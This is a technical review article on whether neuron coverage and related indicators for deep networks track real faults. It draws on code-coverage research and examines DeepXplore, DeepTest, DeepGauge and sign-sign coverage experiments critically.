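# Neuron coverage, model disagreement and gradient norms as tests of deep networks: what they measure and whether they track real faults

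## Faults, failures and what an indicator is supposed to show

A deep neural network is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from numbers that a computer has fitted to examples, rather than from rules that a programmer wrote. Anyone who releases one needs to know whether it is sound and whether it has been tested enough. The direct way to find out is to run the network on many fresh inputs and compare its answers with the right ones. Supplying the right answers is slow and expensive, so researchers have looked for numbers that a computer can calculate from the network more easily, such as the share of its internal units that a set of tests activates, how often two separately trained versions give different answers, and how steeply its error changes as the fitted numbers change. Such a number is an *indicator*. People treat it as a sign of the quality of the network or of its tests, which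 is justified only to the extent that it tracks actual errors.

### What a network computes

A network consists of layers, and each layer consists of simple units, the neurons. A neuron takes the numbers $x_i$ that come from the layer before it, multiplies each by a *weight* $w_i$, adds the products and a constant $b$, and in a common design replaces a negative result with zero:

$$a = \max\Big(0,\; b + \sum_i w_i x_i\Big)$$

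The result $a$ is the neuron's *activation* for that input. In a classifier, the last layer outputs one probability per class, and the prediction is the class with the highest probability.

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce a *loss* function, which measures how far the outputs are from the right answers on the training examples. *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality* (Yan, Tao and colleagues, 2020) writes the loss as the sum of the squared differences between outputs and right answers. The *gradient* is the list of derivatives of the loss, one per weight, each giving how fast the loss changes as that weight changes. Training uses the gradient to move all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, then computes a new gradient and repeats the process many thousands of times.

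### Failures and the faults behind them

A *failure* is a wrong output on a particular input, and a *fault* is whatever causes failures. In *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, Byun, Rayadurgam and Heimdahl place faults in the training data, the model definition or the software framework used for learning. Bad settings can also count as faults, as can wrong regularities that training has left in the weights.

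In ordinary software, a failure can be traced to a specific fault, though the search may be laborious. A programmer sees a wrong total on an invoice, traces it to a statement that adds the tax twice, and edits the statement. When an image classifier labels a mule as a donkey, however, its code has multiplied and added in the same way as it does for every image it classifies correctly. Morovati, Nikanjam and Khomh (2024), in *Fault Localization in Deep Learning-based Software*, point out that a deep-learning program typically runs all of its lines every time, which makes debugging methods that follow the program's control flow ineffective. They add that a wrong classification need not mean there is a bug, because a statistical model cannot be right every time.

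Some faults are in a line of the training script, but running that line does not expose them. Morovati and colleagues describe a programmer who asked on Stack Overflow why a classifier performed badly. The script used a loss function for yes-or-no decisions, but the network had to choose among several classes. The script ran without errors, and the only symptom was poor performance.

One fault can also produce many failures. If a network reads two hundred nearly identical sevens as ones, the errors probably come from a single fault. Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021), in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*, therefore tried to count faults rather than wrong predictions. They collected the images that a network misclassified and described each one by its true label, its predicted label and the features that a second, ready-made image network extracted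 from it. They then compressed these descriptions and used an algorithm to group similar ones. One small digit classifier got 8,055 training images and 1,215 test images wrong, and the algorithm sorted them into 85 clusters, leaving out a few stray images. To check that a cluster represents one fault, they retrained networks on the original data plus 85% of the cluster's images and tested them on the other 15%. They reasoned that if the images in a cluster were misclassified for the same reason, training on most of them should also correct errors on the rest.

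*CAFD* (2026), a later paper on fault detection, counts faults by these clusters and rejects failure rates for comparing test selection methods. The count is still an estimate, since a different feature extractor or minimum cluster size would probably change it. A cluster also contains no program statement to edit, so the only repair is more training.

### What happened with code coverage

Testers of ordinary software faced the problem of easily computed indicators long before deep networks existed. Their standard indicator is *code coverage*, the share of a program that runs under a set of tests, called a test suite. *Statement coverage* measures the share of executable statements that run, and *branch coverage*, or decision coverage, measures the share of decision outcomes that occur. Suppose a function subtracts a discount if the customer is a member and otherwise does nothing. A single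 test with a member runs every statement but covers only half of the branches, because the non-member outcome never occurs.

The argument for coverage is that a test cannot reveal a bug in code it never runs. But running the code may not reveal the bug either. For example, a line that divides by a customer's number of orders fails only when the customer has no orders, and a test suite can run that line a thousand times without including that case.

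Studies usually use a correlation to judge how much a high indicator value means. Pearson's coefficient $r$ runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line. A rank correlation uses only the order of the values. Kendall's $\tau$, for example, is the share of pairs that both measures put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

In *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014) studied five open-source Java programs of roughly 80,000 to 724,000 lines. They drew 31,000 random suites from the developers' tests, 1,000 for each size (3 tests, 10, 30, 100 and so on). They measured how well each suite finds faults with *mutants*, copies of the program with one small deliberate change, such as a negated condition. One score was the share of all detectable mutants that the suite caught, and a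 second, stricter score counted only mutants whose altered line the suite had run.

When suites of all sizes were pooled, coverage correlated strongly with the share of all mutants caught ($\tau$ between 0.79 and 0.95). But larger suites run more code and also catch more mutants, so size alone could produce much of that correlation. Among suites of equal size, the correlation was always lower. For Joda Time, a date library, it dropped from at least 0.80 to about zero, and for Apache POI, which handles Microsoft documents, it dropped from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85. With size held equal, the correlation was generally moderate (0.4 to 0.7) for the share of all mutants and low (under 0.4) for the stricter score. The common summary that coverage correlates "weakly" with fault detection is therefore accurate for the stricter score but slightly understates the correlation for the share of all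 mutants. More demanding kinds of coverage did no better than statement coverage. Inozemtseva and Holmes concluded that coverage is good for finding untested code but bad as a target.

They acknowledge limits to their study. Mutants are not real bugs, and the researchers treated every mutant that the developers' full suite missed as undetectable, which removed 35% of the mutants in one program.

Gopinath, Jensen and Groce (2014) seemed to find the opposite in a paper at the same conference, *Code coverage for suite evaluation by developers*. They compared many open-source projects with one another, whereas Inozemtseva and Holmes had compared suites for the same program, and they found that statement coverage best predicted the detection of mutants. They noted that practitioners seldom choose among a thousand suites and instead want to know whether the one they have is any good. By 2015 programmers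 were debating the Inozemtseva and Holmes result on Hacker News and Reddit, and *Should We Use Mutation Score Instead of Coverage* (2015) is a worried reply to those debates from a researcher who studies mutants.

Chen, Gopinath, Holmes and colleagues brought the two sides together in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size* (2020) and objected to fixing the size of suites. Developers write tests to exercise a feature or expose a bug, not to reach a set number, so a random draw of thirty tests doesn't resemble a real suite. Coverage and size are also so closely related that holding size fixed is bound to weaken the correlation between coverage and fault detection, whether coverage or size is the actual cause.

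They add a statistical trap. If the outcome is a plain yes or no (the suite catches a given bug or misses it), $r$ cannot reach 1. For a normally distributed indicator and a share $p$ of suites that catch the bug, its ceiling is

$$r_{\max} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi\,p(1-p)}}\; e^{-z^2/2}$$

where $z$ is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability $p$. The ceiling is about 0.8 when half the suites succeed and 0.58 when nine in ten do. In one real case, 23 of 6,068 tests exposed a bug in the Closure compiler. A random tenth of those tests catches the bug 91% of the time, and at that rate even a perfect indicator could not score above 0.56, which a reader would take for a middling result. This objection hits studies that correlate an indicator with the detection of single bugs. It does not touch Inozemtseva and Holmes, whose outcome was a share of many mutants.

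Chen and colleagues used 231 real bugs to compare coverage-guided test suites with random suites containing the same number of tests. They built each coverage-guided suite by adding a test only when it raised coverage. These suites caught the bugs more often on average, so coverage carries some information beyond the number of tests.

Evidence from bugs in the field is mixed. *On the Effectiveness of Snapshot Testing* (2026) summarises two studies by Kochhar and colleagues. One found that coverage correlated with test effectiveness in two large systems, moderately in one and strongly in the other. The other study, of 100 Java projects, found no significant correlation between coverage and the number of bugs found after release.

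The newest replication, *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026), used 101,123 tests that 11 language models wrote for 318 Java methods with known real bugs. When the models were given the corrected code, those with higher average branch coverage also caught more bugs ($r = 0.86$, though from only 13 data points, one per model setting). Among suites from a single model, correlations were mostly below 0.2. The number of tests mattered little. When the models were given the buggy code, coverage was not a useful indicator in any comparison. In one example, a function for comparing texts wrongly reported two equal texts as different, and the model wrote a test asserting that they are different. Such a test raises coverage by running the faulty code, but it passes and so doesn't reveal the bug.

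Coverage seems better at separating weak sources of tests from strong ones than at ranking suites from the same source, although Kochhar's study of 100 projects does not fit that pattern. It also tells suites apart poorly when they all score near the maximum. In *Evaluating the effectiveness of class-level LLM-generated test suites in Python* (2026), line coverage was close to 100% but the share of mutants caught varied widely, and the correlation between the two was 0.11.

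Code coverage is close to useless for a network because a single input runs nearly all the code. Researchers instead counted the neurons that a test suite activates, treating neurons like statements in a program. Yan and colleagues doubt that this analogy holds. A newly covered statement means that the tests have reached new functionality. But a network's behaviour varies continuously and may depend on the whole pattern of activations, so one more active neuron may have no particular meaning.

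### Three questions that people confuse

Code coverage measures tests, but people use the indicators for networks to judge whether a test suite is thorough, whether a particular prediction is wrong, and whether a network is good. Any of these can be true without the others. A thorough suite finds few failures in a good network and many in a bad one, so the number of failures reflects the network as much as the suite. A network that is right 99% of the time still makes errors, and an indicator that correctly ranks it above other networks may not help identify the 1% of its predictions that are wrong.

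Some studies move from one question to another. Yan and colleagues, for example, examined whether networks improve when trained on inputs that raise coverage, which uses a measure of tests as a predictor of network quality. In ordinary software, that step assumes that more coverage exposes more bugs, that developers fix them, and that the program improves as a result. Each of these assumptions needs its own evidence when the program is a network.

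Even thoroughness is not one thing. Byun and colleagues judge a suite by how well it triggers failures, by how closely it resembles the inputs that the network will meet in use, and by how much the network improves after retraining on it. These aims pull against each other. The accuracy of a network $f$ on a test suite $D$ of inputs $x$ with right answers $y$ is

$$\hat{\gamma} = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(x,y)\in D} \mathbf{1}[f(x)=y]$$

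where the bracket counts 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. This estimates accuracy in use only if $D$ resembles the inputs in use. A suite full of hard cases is excellent for finding failures and makes the network look worse than it is.

The kind of failure also matters. Byun and colleagues contrast a network that confuses a mule with a donkey, which look alike, with one that mistakes a donkey for a cat because someone has slightly altered the image to cause the error (an *adversarial example*). They consider it unknown whether resistance to adversarial examples goes along with accuracy on ordinary images, and they want separate tests for each.

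### What a fair test of an indicator needs

The record of faults has to be independent of the indicator. It can come from real bugs in a project's history, mutants, or wrong predictions that people have labelled, though each source has its own bias. Aghababaeyan and colleagues complain that most work on coverage of networks relies on adversarial examples, which are mostly unrealistic and do not necessarily reflect natural failures. Their own results depended on how they measured failure. In preliminary runs, neither coverage nor the diversity of the test images correlated significantly with the rate of wrong predictions. When they used clusters of wrong predictions instead, one measure of diversity did correlate. They had a good reason for the change, but a measure adopted after a null result deserves some extra suspicion.

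Studies need to control for the size of a test suite, because adding an input can never lower the suite's coverage or the number of failures it finds. Given the argument over Java programs, comparing a suite with random suites of the same size looks safer than correlating coverage with failures found among suites of one fixed size.

An indicator also has to beat a simple baseline. For a test suite, the baseline is a random sample of the same size. For a single prediction, it is the probability the network assigns to its answer. For a whole network, it is accuracy on held-out data, meaning labelled inputs not used in training. If an indicator ranks networks no better than accuracy on a few hundred labelled examples would, it is useful only if it takes less effort than labelling those examples.

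Finally, an indicator should be tested on more than one kind of fault, because one that reacts to a bad learning rate (the setting for the size of each training step) may not react to wrong labels. *Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks* (2024) uses a catalogue of 92 types of fault in five groups, which Humbatova and colleagues compiled from 1,059 forum posts and bug reports and from interviews with 20 developers. According to *Leveraging Data Characteristics for Bug Localization in Deep Learning Programs* (2024), faults in three of the groups (use of the graphics processor, calls to the programming library, and the shape or format of data) make the program crash. Crashes are obvious without an indicator, but faults in the model's structure and in its training typically leave a program that runs and learns badly.

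## Neuron coverage: how it is computed and why it was proposed

Neuron coverage is the share of a network's neurons that a test suite activates. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) proposed it in *DeepXplore* as a substitute for code coverage and built a tool that uses it to search for errors. Many variations followed. Guo, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models*, review 89 papers and trace the whole line of work back to DeepXplore. They describe its underlying assumption, that exercising more of a network's behaviour makes finding errors more likely, but still list the link between coverage and the aims of testing as an open problem.

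### Counting active neurons

The tester first chooses a threshold $t$. A neuron counts as covered if its activation exceeds $t$ on at least one input of the test suite. If $N$ is the set of neurons, $T$ the test suite and $a_n(x)$ the activation of neuron $n$ on input $x$, then

$$\mathrm{NC}(T) = \frac{|\{n \in N : \exists x \in T,\; a_n(x) > t\}|}{|N|}$$

The symbol $\exists$ means "there is". The formula printed in DeepXplore has $\forall$, "for all", in its place, which would count only the neurons that are active on every input. This must be a slip, because the paper's text requires a neuron to be active on only one input. *Towards Understanding Deep Learning Model in Image Recognition via Coverage Test* (2025) repeats the slip, while Huang, Kroening and colleagues (2018) give the correct version in *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks*. If the measure were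 programmed with $\forall$, adding inputs to a test suite could never raise its coverage.

Take a network with four neurons and a test suite that grows by one input at a time:

| Input | Activations of the four neurons | Prediction | Coverage so far, $t = 0.25$ | Coverage so far, $t = 0.75$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9, 0.1, 0, 0.3 | right | 50% | 25% |
| 2 | 0.8, 0.3, 0, 0.2 | right | 75% | 25% |
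| 3 | 0.85, 0.28, 0, 0.29 | wrong | 75% | 25% |
| 4 | 0, 0, 0.8, 0 | right | 100% | 50% |

After two inputs, coverage is 75% at the lower threshold and 25% at the higher one. The third input is the only one the network gets wrong, so a tester would most want to keep it, but it adds no coverage because it activates no neurons that the first two didn't. The fourth input, which the network gets right, raises coverage at both thresholds.

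Neuron coverage is calculated without using the network's prediction or the correct answer. It can therefore track failures only if failing inputs tend to activate neurons that other inputs do not, and only experiments can show whether this happens.

### Scaling, averaging and what counts as a neuron

Activations in one layer may run from 0 to 1 and in another from 0 to 50, so a single threshold would treat the layers very differently. Pei and colleagues therefore rescale the activations in networks where the ranges differ. For each input, they subtract the smallest activation in the layer and divide by the spread:

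$$a'_n(x) = \frac{a_n(x) - \min_m a_m(x)}{\max_m a_m(x) - \min_m a_m(x)}$$

where $m$ runs over the neurons of that layer. Suppose the four neurons above form one layer, and a very faint image produces the activations 0.04, 0.01, 0 and 0.02. Without scaling, the image covers nothing at a threshold of 0.25. After scaling, the activations become 1, 0.25, 0 and 0.5, and two neurons count as covered. The most active neuron of a layer always scales to 1, however weak its response.

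In *DeepGauge*, Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2018) object that a scaled value of 0.3 therefore means different things for different inputs. They also object to using one threshold for all neurons. Some neurons have high activations that hardly vary, and others have low activations that vary a lot, so one neuron may easily exceed a threshold that another cannot reach.

Most layers in image networks are *convolutional*. Such a layer slides a small filter across the image and records the filter's response at each position, so one filter produces a grid of numbers rather than the single number needed for comparison with the threshold. *DeepTest* (Tian, Jana and colleagues, 2017) treats the filter as one neuron and averages the grid. A filter that responds at 0.9 in one of nine positions and at 0 in the others averages 0.1, so it does not count as covered at the paper's threshold of 0.2. It would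 count if *DeepTest* used the largest response instead. Averaging therefore makes filters that respond all over the image, such as those for texture, more likely to count as covered than filters that respond to one small object.

Researchers also choose which neurons to count. Huang and colleagues count only those in the layers between input and output. Tian and colleagues also test a recurrent network, which processes a sequence of images by running the same neurons repeatedly. They count each neuron separately at each step.

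With this many settings, a coverage figure means little on its own. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022) gives 0 as the usual threshold, but Pei and colleagues used thresholds of 0, 0.25 and 0.75 in different experiments in a single paper.

### How DeepXplore searches for errors

Pei and colleagues argued that ordinary test sets exercise only a small part of what a network has learned. They illustrated this with a toy network that tells faces from cars, in which one neuron responds to noses and another to the colour red. Few test images make both neurons respond strongly, as a clown with a red nose would. If the network mistook the clown for a car, ordinary testing would probably miss the error.

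The clown example is a good argument for testing unusual combinations, but neuron coverage only measures whether each neuron has been activated by at least one input. Once a red car and an ordinary face have activated the two neurons separately, adding the clown does not increase coverage.

DeepXplore needs several networks trained for the same task and a supply of unlabelled inputs. For images, the search works as follows:

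1. Take an image that all the networks assign to the same class $c$.
2. Pick one network $j$ at random. The aim is to alter the image so that this network's probability for $c$ falls while the probabilities from the other networks stay high.
3. Pick a neuron $n$ that no input has activated so far. The second aim is to raise its activation.
4. Compute how the combined objective changes with each pixel, and move the image a small step in the direction that raises the objective. The weights stay fixed, whereas in training the inputs stay fixed and the weights move.
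5. Repeat steps 3 and 4, picking an inactive neuron afresh each time, until network $j$ disagrees with the others. Save the altered image, record the neurons it activates and go on to the next image, until coverage reaches a chosen target.

The combined objective is

$$\underbrace{\sum_{k \neq j} F_k(x)[c] - \lambda_1 F_j(x)[c]}_{\text{disagreement}} \;+\; \underbrace{\lambda_2\, a_n(x)}_{\text{coverage}}$$

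where $F_k(x)[c]$ is the probability that network $k$ gives to class $c$. The constants $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set how much weight the search puts on changing network $j$'s answer and on activating the new neuron.

Restrictions keep the altered inputs plausible. In most of the image experiments, the tool can only brighten or darken the whole picture. For Android apps, it can add entries to the file that lists an app's permissions and components but cannot delete any, so that the app keeps working.

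If the networks disagree about the class of an image, at least one of them is wrong, so errors can be found without labelling the image. This method misses errors that all the networks share. Pei and colleagues thought such errors unlikely among independently built networks, but Sekhon and Fleming (2019), in *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning*, ran the DeepXplore code on digit classifiers and found shared errors that it passed as correct. The code also flagged some correct predictions as errors.

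Pei and colleagues tested fifteen networks, three each for handwritten digits, photographs, driving scenes, PDF files and Android apps. DeepXplore started from 2,000 inputs per network and found between 789 and 2,000 inputs that made the networks disagree, averaging about one per second on a laptop. In one driving scene, a network correctly steered left, but it steered right, into the guardrail, after DeepXplore darkened the picture slightly.

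These errors are real, but they are evidence for the search as a whole rather than for neuron coverage in particular. The loop stops when the networks disagree, whether or not any chosen neuron has crossed the threshold, and the disagreement term could find such inputs without a coverage term.

### The evidence for neuron coverage itself

Pei and colleagues first compared neuron coverage with code coverage. Ten randomly chosen test inputs ran every line of code for every network, but at a threshold of 0.75 they never covered more than 34% of the neurons. They covered 26% to 33% in the digit networks and at most 1.5% in the photograph networks. Even the full set of 10,000 digit test images covered only 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the neurons in the three digit networks, although the full PDF test set reached 100%.

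The comparison confirms that code coverage is no use for testing networks, but is much weaker evidence that neuron coverage is useful, because a metric can be hard to raise and still be unrelated to errors.

The next experiment tested whether active neurons reflect what is in the picture. In a digit-recognition network with 268 neurons, an image activated about 84. Two images of the same digit shared 74 active neurons on average, while images of different digits shared 46. A test suite with several different digits will therefore tend to cover more neurons than a suite with only one. This is reasonable for a measure of variety, but a tester can get the same information by counting the different digits in the suite.

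The most direct evidence comes from Pei and colleagues, who ran the search with and without the coverage term, each time starting from 2,000 digit images. They measured diversity as the average distance between an altered image and its original, where distance is the sum of the differences over all pixels.

| Run | Coverage without → with the term | Distance from original | Disagreements found |
|---|---|---|---|
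| 1 | 69.4% → 70.6% | 237.9 → 283.3 | 871 → 776 |
| 2 | 66.7% → 67.8% | 194.6 → 253.2 | 789 → 680 |
| 3 | 68.9% → 70.2% | 170.8 → 182.7 | 734 → 658 |

The coverage term raised coverage by a little over one percentage point and cut the number of disagreements by 10% to 14%. Pei and colleagues consider this tradeoff worthwhile because many disagreements can share one root cause, and a smaller but more diverse set may therefore be more useful.

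That is a fair objection to counting failures, but distance from the original image is a poor measure of the number of root causes. The tool could only change brightness in this experiment, so a larger distance mostly means a larger change in brightness. Pei and colleagues did not count the distinct faults behind either set of images, so the experiment doesn't show whether the coverage term helped find more faults.

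They also measured how long the search took to find its first disagreement. As they raised the weight $\lambda_2$ from 0.5 to 3, the time rose for all five kinds of data, as one would expect if the second aim competes with the first. It rose from 0.19 to 0.26 seconds for digits and from 0.09 to 0.25 seconds for PDF files.

Pei and colleagues added 100 inputs from DeepXplore to the training data of the digit networks, using the networks' majority vote as the label. Accuracy improved by 1 to 3 percentage points more than with the same number of random or adversarial inputs. But they did not retrain on inputs that DeepXplore had found with the coverage term switched off, so the gain may come entirely from the search for disagreements between the networks.

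### DeepTest and self-driving cars

Tian and colleagues applied neuron coverage to three networks that had placed second, third and sixth in a public self-driving competition. Each network looks at camera images and outputs a steering angle. DeepTest needs only one network at a time, because it replaces the comparison between networks with a rule that fog, rain or a slight rotation of the picture should hardly change the steering. An altered image counts as an error if

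$$(\hat\theta - \theta)^2 > \lambda \cdot \mathrm{MSE}$$

where $\hat\theta$ is the human driver's angle for the original image, $\theta$ is the network's angle for the altered one, and MSE is the network's mean squared error on the original images.

The tool's coverage-guided search applies two random changes to an image, such as a blur and a shift. If the resulting image activates new neurons, the tool keeps it, tries the same changes again and applies further changes to it. Starting from 100 images, the search raised coverage from 46% to 88% in one network. In a component of another network, the original 100 images already covered 97% of neurons, and the search added one percentage point.

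With $\lambda = 5$, DeepTest reported 6,339 errors, of which Tian and colleagues rejected 130 after looking at the images. Only 820 of the errors came from the coverage-guided search, although the total is often taken as a success for neuron coverage. Another 4,448 came from fog and 741 from rain, which DeepTest added to images without using coverage. The guided search produced far fewer images than the other methods, so its error rate per image may well be high. Tian and colleagues give no error count for changes combined at random, which would show what coverage contributed.

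They also tried to justify the measure by relating the coverage of single images to the steering angle. The rank correlation was 0.78 in one network and about −0.1 in the other two. Even the correlation of 0.78 is with the size and direction of the angle, not with whether the angle is wrong.

### Saturation

A neuron stays covered once any input has activated it, so coverage rises quickly at first and then levels off. If neuron $n$ is active on a share $p_n$ of all inputs, the expected coverage of $m$ randomly drawn inputs is

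$$1 - \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{n \in N} (1 - p_n)^m$$

A neuron that is active on 30% of inputs has a 97% chance of being covered after ten inputs, while one that is active on 0.1% of inputs has a 1% chance. Lowering the threshold raises $p_n$, the probability that neuron $n$ is active on an input, and at a threshold of 0 many neurons are active on most inputs.

Sekhon and Fleming found an extreme case in LeNet-1, a digit classifier with 52 neurons. At a threshold of 0, two inputs generated by DeepXplore covered every neuron. The search later found many more errors, so full coverage did not mean that testing was finished. Pei and colleagues themselves reached 100% coverage in all fifteen networks with 6 to 35 starting inputs for each kind of data. However, for the digit, photograph and driving networks, they left out the fully connected layers, where some neurons are very hard to activate.

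Saturation can even happen within one class. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* (2021) gives an example with two neurons in which images of the digit 1 alone bring coverage to its maximum. Adding the other nine digits would make the test suite far more varied without changing its coverage.

An experiment by Sun and colleagues, often cited in this argument, found that 25 random digit images gave almost complete coverage. This result deserves caution because the images may not have achieved that coverage by themselves. According to Mani, Tamilselvam and colleagues (2019), in *Coverage Testing of Deep Learning Models using Dataset Characterization*, the experimenters gave inactive neurons a random value between 0 and 0.1.

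The threshold stated for the other figure, which seems to show the opposite, is probably a mistake. Sekhon and Fleming report that ten random inputs cover an average of only 30.5% of neurons in three digit networks at a threshold of 0, but that is exactly the average of the three values that Pei and colleagues measured at 0.75.

Raising the threshold delays saturation but does not make neuron coverage sensitive to errors. Ma and colleagues computed coverage for the original test images and for test data with adversarial examples, using thresholds of 0, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.75. At each threshold, the two sets had almost the same coverage, for both digits and photographs. Coverage could have risen at 0.75, where Pei and colleagues found that the digit test set leaves about 42% of LeNet-1 uncovered. Like the third input in the table of four neurons, the adversarial examples produced wrong answers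 with neurons that were already covered.

A high threshold also makes uncovered neurons hard to interpret. Some may be involved in behaviour that nobody has tested, and others may never exceed the threshold on any realistic input. Ma and colleagues proposed replacing the single threshold with a separate range for each neuron, taken from its activations on the training data.

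## Finer measures of coverage: ranges, patterns and distributions

Plain neuron coverage records only whether each neuron has crossed a threshold, so a few inputs can be enough to reach full coverage. Later measures also record how much of its usual range each neuron has used, which neurons are most active in a layer, how neurons in neighbouring layers affect each other, or how a layer's activations are distributed.

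### Ranges and patterns in DeepGauge

Ma and colleagues set the limits of each neuron's range at its lowest and highest activation on the training data. They treat the values in between as the neuron's main function and the values outside as corner cases, and they expect faults in both regions. *K-multisection neuron coverage* divides each neuron's range into $k$ equal sections and gives the share of sections that the test suite $T$ reaches:

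$$\mathrm{KMNC}(T,k) = \frac{\sum_{n \in N} (\text{number of sections of } n \text{ that } T \text{ reaches})}{k \times |N|}$$

Two measures count the corner cases. *Strong neuron activation coverage* is the share of neurons whose output exceeds its training maximum on at least one test input. *Neuron boundary coverage* also counts neurons whose output falls below its training minimum, and divides the total by $2|N|$ because each neuron has two boundaries.

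Suppose a neuron ranged from 0 to 2 on the training data, and this range is divided into four equal sections. If four test inputs give the neuron the values 0.1, 0.4, 1.7 and 2.3, the first two fall in the lowest section and 1.7 falls in the highest, so the suite covers two of the four sections. The value 2.3 is outside the range and crosses the upper boundary. If the neuron replaces negative results with zero, no input can cross the lower boundary, so its boundary coverage cannot exceed half.

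Multisection coverage rises slowly because each input gives a neuron only one value and so covers at most one of its sections. With 1,000 sections per neuron, one input can cover at most 0.1% of the total. *DeepGini* (2019) points out that almost every test, taken alone, therefore gets the same score, which makes the measure useless for ranking individual inputs.

Ma and colleagues also compare neurons within a layer. *Top-k neuron coverage* is the share of neurons that are among the $k$ most active in their layer on at least one input. For *top-k neuron patterns*, the tester lists the $k$ most active neurons of every layer for each input and counts the distinct lists. At $k = 1$, a network with two layers of three neurons has nine possible patterns, and each further layer of three neurons triples that number.

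Ma and colleagues added adversarial examples to ordinary test sets to find out whether the measures respond to errors. The table shows coverage before and after adding them for a digit classifier and a photograph classifier, each tested with a different attack.

| Measure | LeNet-4, digits | ResNet-50, photographs |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000-section coverage | 39.7% → 52.3% | 22.8% → 29.6% |
| Boundary coverage | 9.1% → 16.2% | 4.1% → 11.5% |
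| Strong activation coverage | 13.5% → 27.7% | 4.7% → 13.1% |
| Top-1 neuron coverage | 62.2% → 66.2% | 26.8% → 29.1% |
| Top-1 patterns | 787 → 1,395 | 4,999 → 9,998 |

All the finer measures rose when adversarial examples were added, whereas plain neuron coverage had hardly moved. But the added examples also doubled the size of each suite, from 10,000 to 20,000 digits and from 5,000 to 10,000 photographs, and Ma and colleagues did not try adding the same number of ordinary images instead. For photographs, the pattern count rises with the number of images because almost every image produces its own pattern. The result also depends on the attack. Carlini and Wagner's attack, which makes smaller changes, left the strong activation coverage of LeNet-4 unchanged at 13.5%.

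Even the boundary measures have a baseline that depends on the relative sizes of the training and test sets. If 60,000 training digits and 10,000 test digits come from the same source, a neuron's highest activation over all 70,000 has about a 14% chance of falling in the test set. Strong activation coverage on the original test set was 13.5% in LeNet-4 and 14.9% in LeNet-5, so these values need not mean that the suite contains anything unusual. The calculation does not fit LeNet-1, which reached 38.5%, or the two photograph networks, which reached almost 5% where chance would give less than 0.4%.

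*An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* reports experiments that kept suites at 1,000 digit images and replaced between 1% and 10% of them with adversarial examples. Coverage rose for ten of the 14 measures and settings tried, including all the range and boundary measures, so suite size alone does not explain the DeepGauge result. The researchers also tried images with a small white square, which a network trained on tampered data had learned to classify as a 7. With these images, only five of the 14 rose, again including the range and boundary measures, and four fell. The paper scales its main results so that the largest change in each measure has the same height, which hides how large the changes were.

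Variety had a clearer effect. With 800 digits per suite, 11 of the 14 measures were highest when the suite contained all ten digits. Accuracy stayed between 95% and 98%.

### Borrowing the aviation rule

Safety standards set coverage targets for ordinary software. According to Ma and colleagues, a European space standard, ECSS-E-ST-40C, demands 100% statement coverage for software at two critical levels. Aviation guidance for the most critical software uses a stricter rule, *modified condition/decision coverage* (MC/DC), under which the tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Testing Deep Neural Networks*, explain it with a decision that is true if $a > 3$ or $b = 0$, provided that $c \neq 4$:

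| Test | $a > 3$ | $b = 0$ | $c \neq 4$ | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | false | true | false | false |
| 2 | true | false | true | true |
| 3 | false | false | true | false |
| 4 | false | true | true | true |

Across tests 1 and 2, every condition and the outcome are both true and false. This pair doesn't show which conditions affect the outcome, because all three change at once. Tests 2 and 3 differ only in $a > 3$, and the outcome changes, so this condition affects the outcome by itself. Tests 3 and 4 show the same for $b = 0$, and tests 1 and 4 for $c \neq 4$.

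Sun and colleagues apply the rule to a network by treating a neuron as the decision and the neurons in the layer before it as the conditions. A neuron's sign is negative if its weighted sum is below zero, in which case the network replaces the sum with zero, and positive otherwise. *Sign-sign coverage* is the share of condition-decision pairs for which the test suite contains two inputs between which both neurons change sign and every other neuron in the condition neuron's layer keeps its sign.

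Three variants replace a change of sign with a change of value that the tester considers large. In *sign-value coverage*, the condition neuron changes sign and the decision neuron changes only in value. In *value-sign coverage*, no neuron in the condition's layer changes sign, but the decision neuron does. *Value-value coverage* requires large changes in value but no change of sign in either neuron.

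The parallel with aviation software is looser than it looks, because a neuron can keep its sign while its value changes a great deal. In one of Sun and colleagues' examples, a decision neuron computes $2a_1 - 7a_2 + a_3$. Between two inputs, $a_1$ falls from 0.4 to 0, $a_2$ rises from 0 to 2, and $a_3$ stays at 0, so the sum drops from 0.8 to −14. Among the condition neurons, only $a_1$ changes sign, since a weighted sum of exactly zero counts as positive. The pair formed by $a_1$ and the decision neuron therefore counts as covered, even though $a_2$ caused the decision neuron's sign to change. If $a_2$ had stayed at 0, the sum would have fallen only to 0, and the decision neuron would have kept its sign.

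The criteria also take a lot of computation to test. Two neighbouring layers of 100 neurons each contain 10,000 pairs, and each pair needs its own two inputs. Sun and colleagues search for these inputs with linear programming, a standard optimisation method, which works because the network is linear while the same neurons stay active. Each call took between 0.5 and 0.9 seconds in small digit classifiers, so 10,000 calls would take one to three hours. Checking only the ten strongest connections into each neuron gave similar results with far fewer pairs. For large networks, they used a gradient search, which may fail to find suitable inputs even when they exist.

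Measuring an existing suite also takes a lot of computation, since 10,000 inputs form about 50 million pairs. Pairs of ordinary images seldom isolate the effect of one neuron. In *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks*, standard test sets reached 6% to 44% sign-sign coverage in five networks.

Sun and colleagues generated inputs that reached 87% to 100% sign-sign coverage in ten digit classifiers. Between 6% and 19% of the generated pairs contained an adversarial example. This is weak evidence for the criterion itself, because the optimiser also minimised the difference between the two inputs, and there was no comparison run without the coverage requirement.

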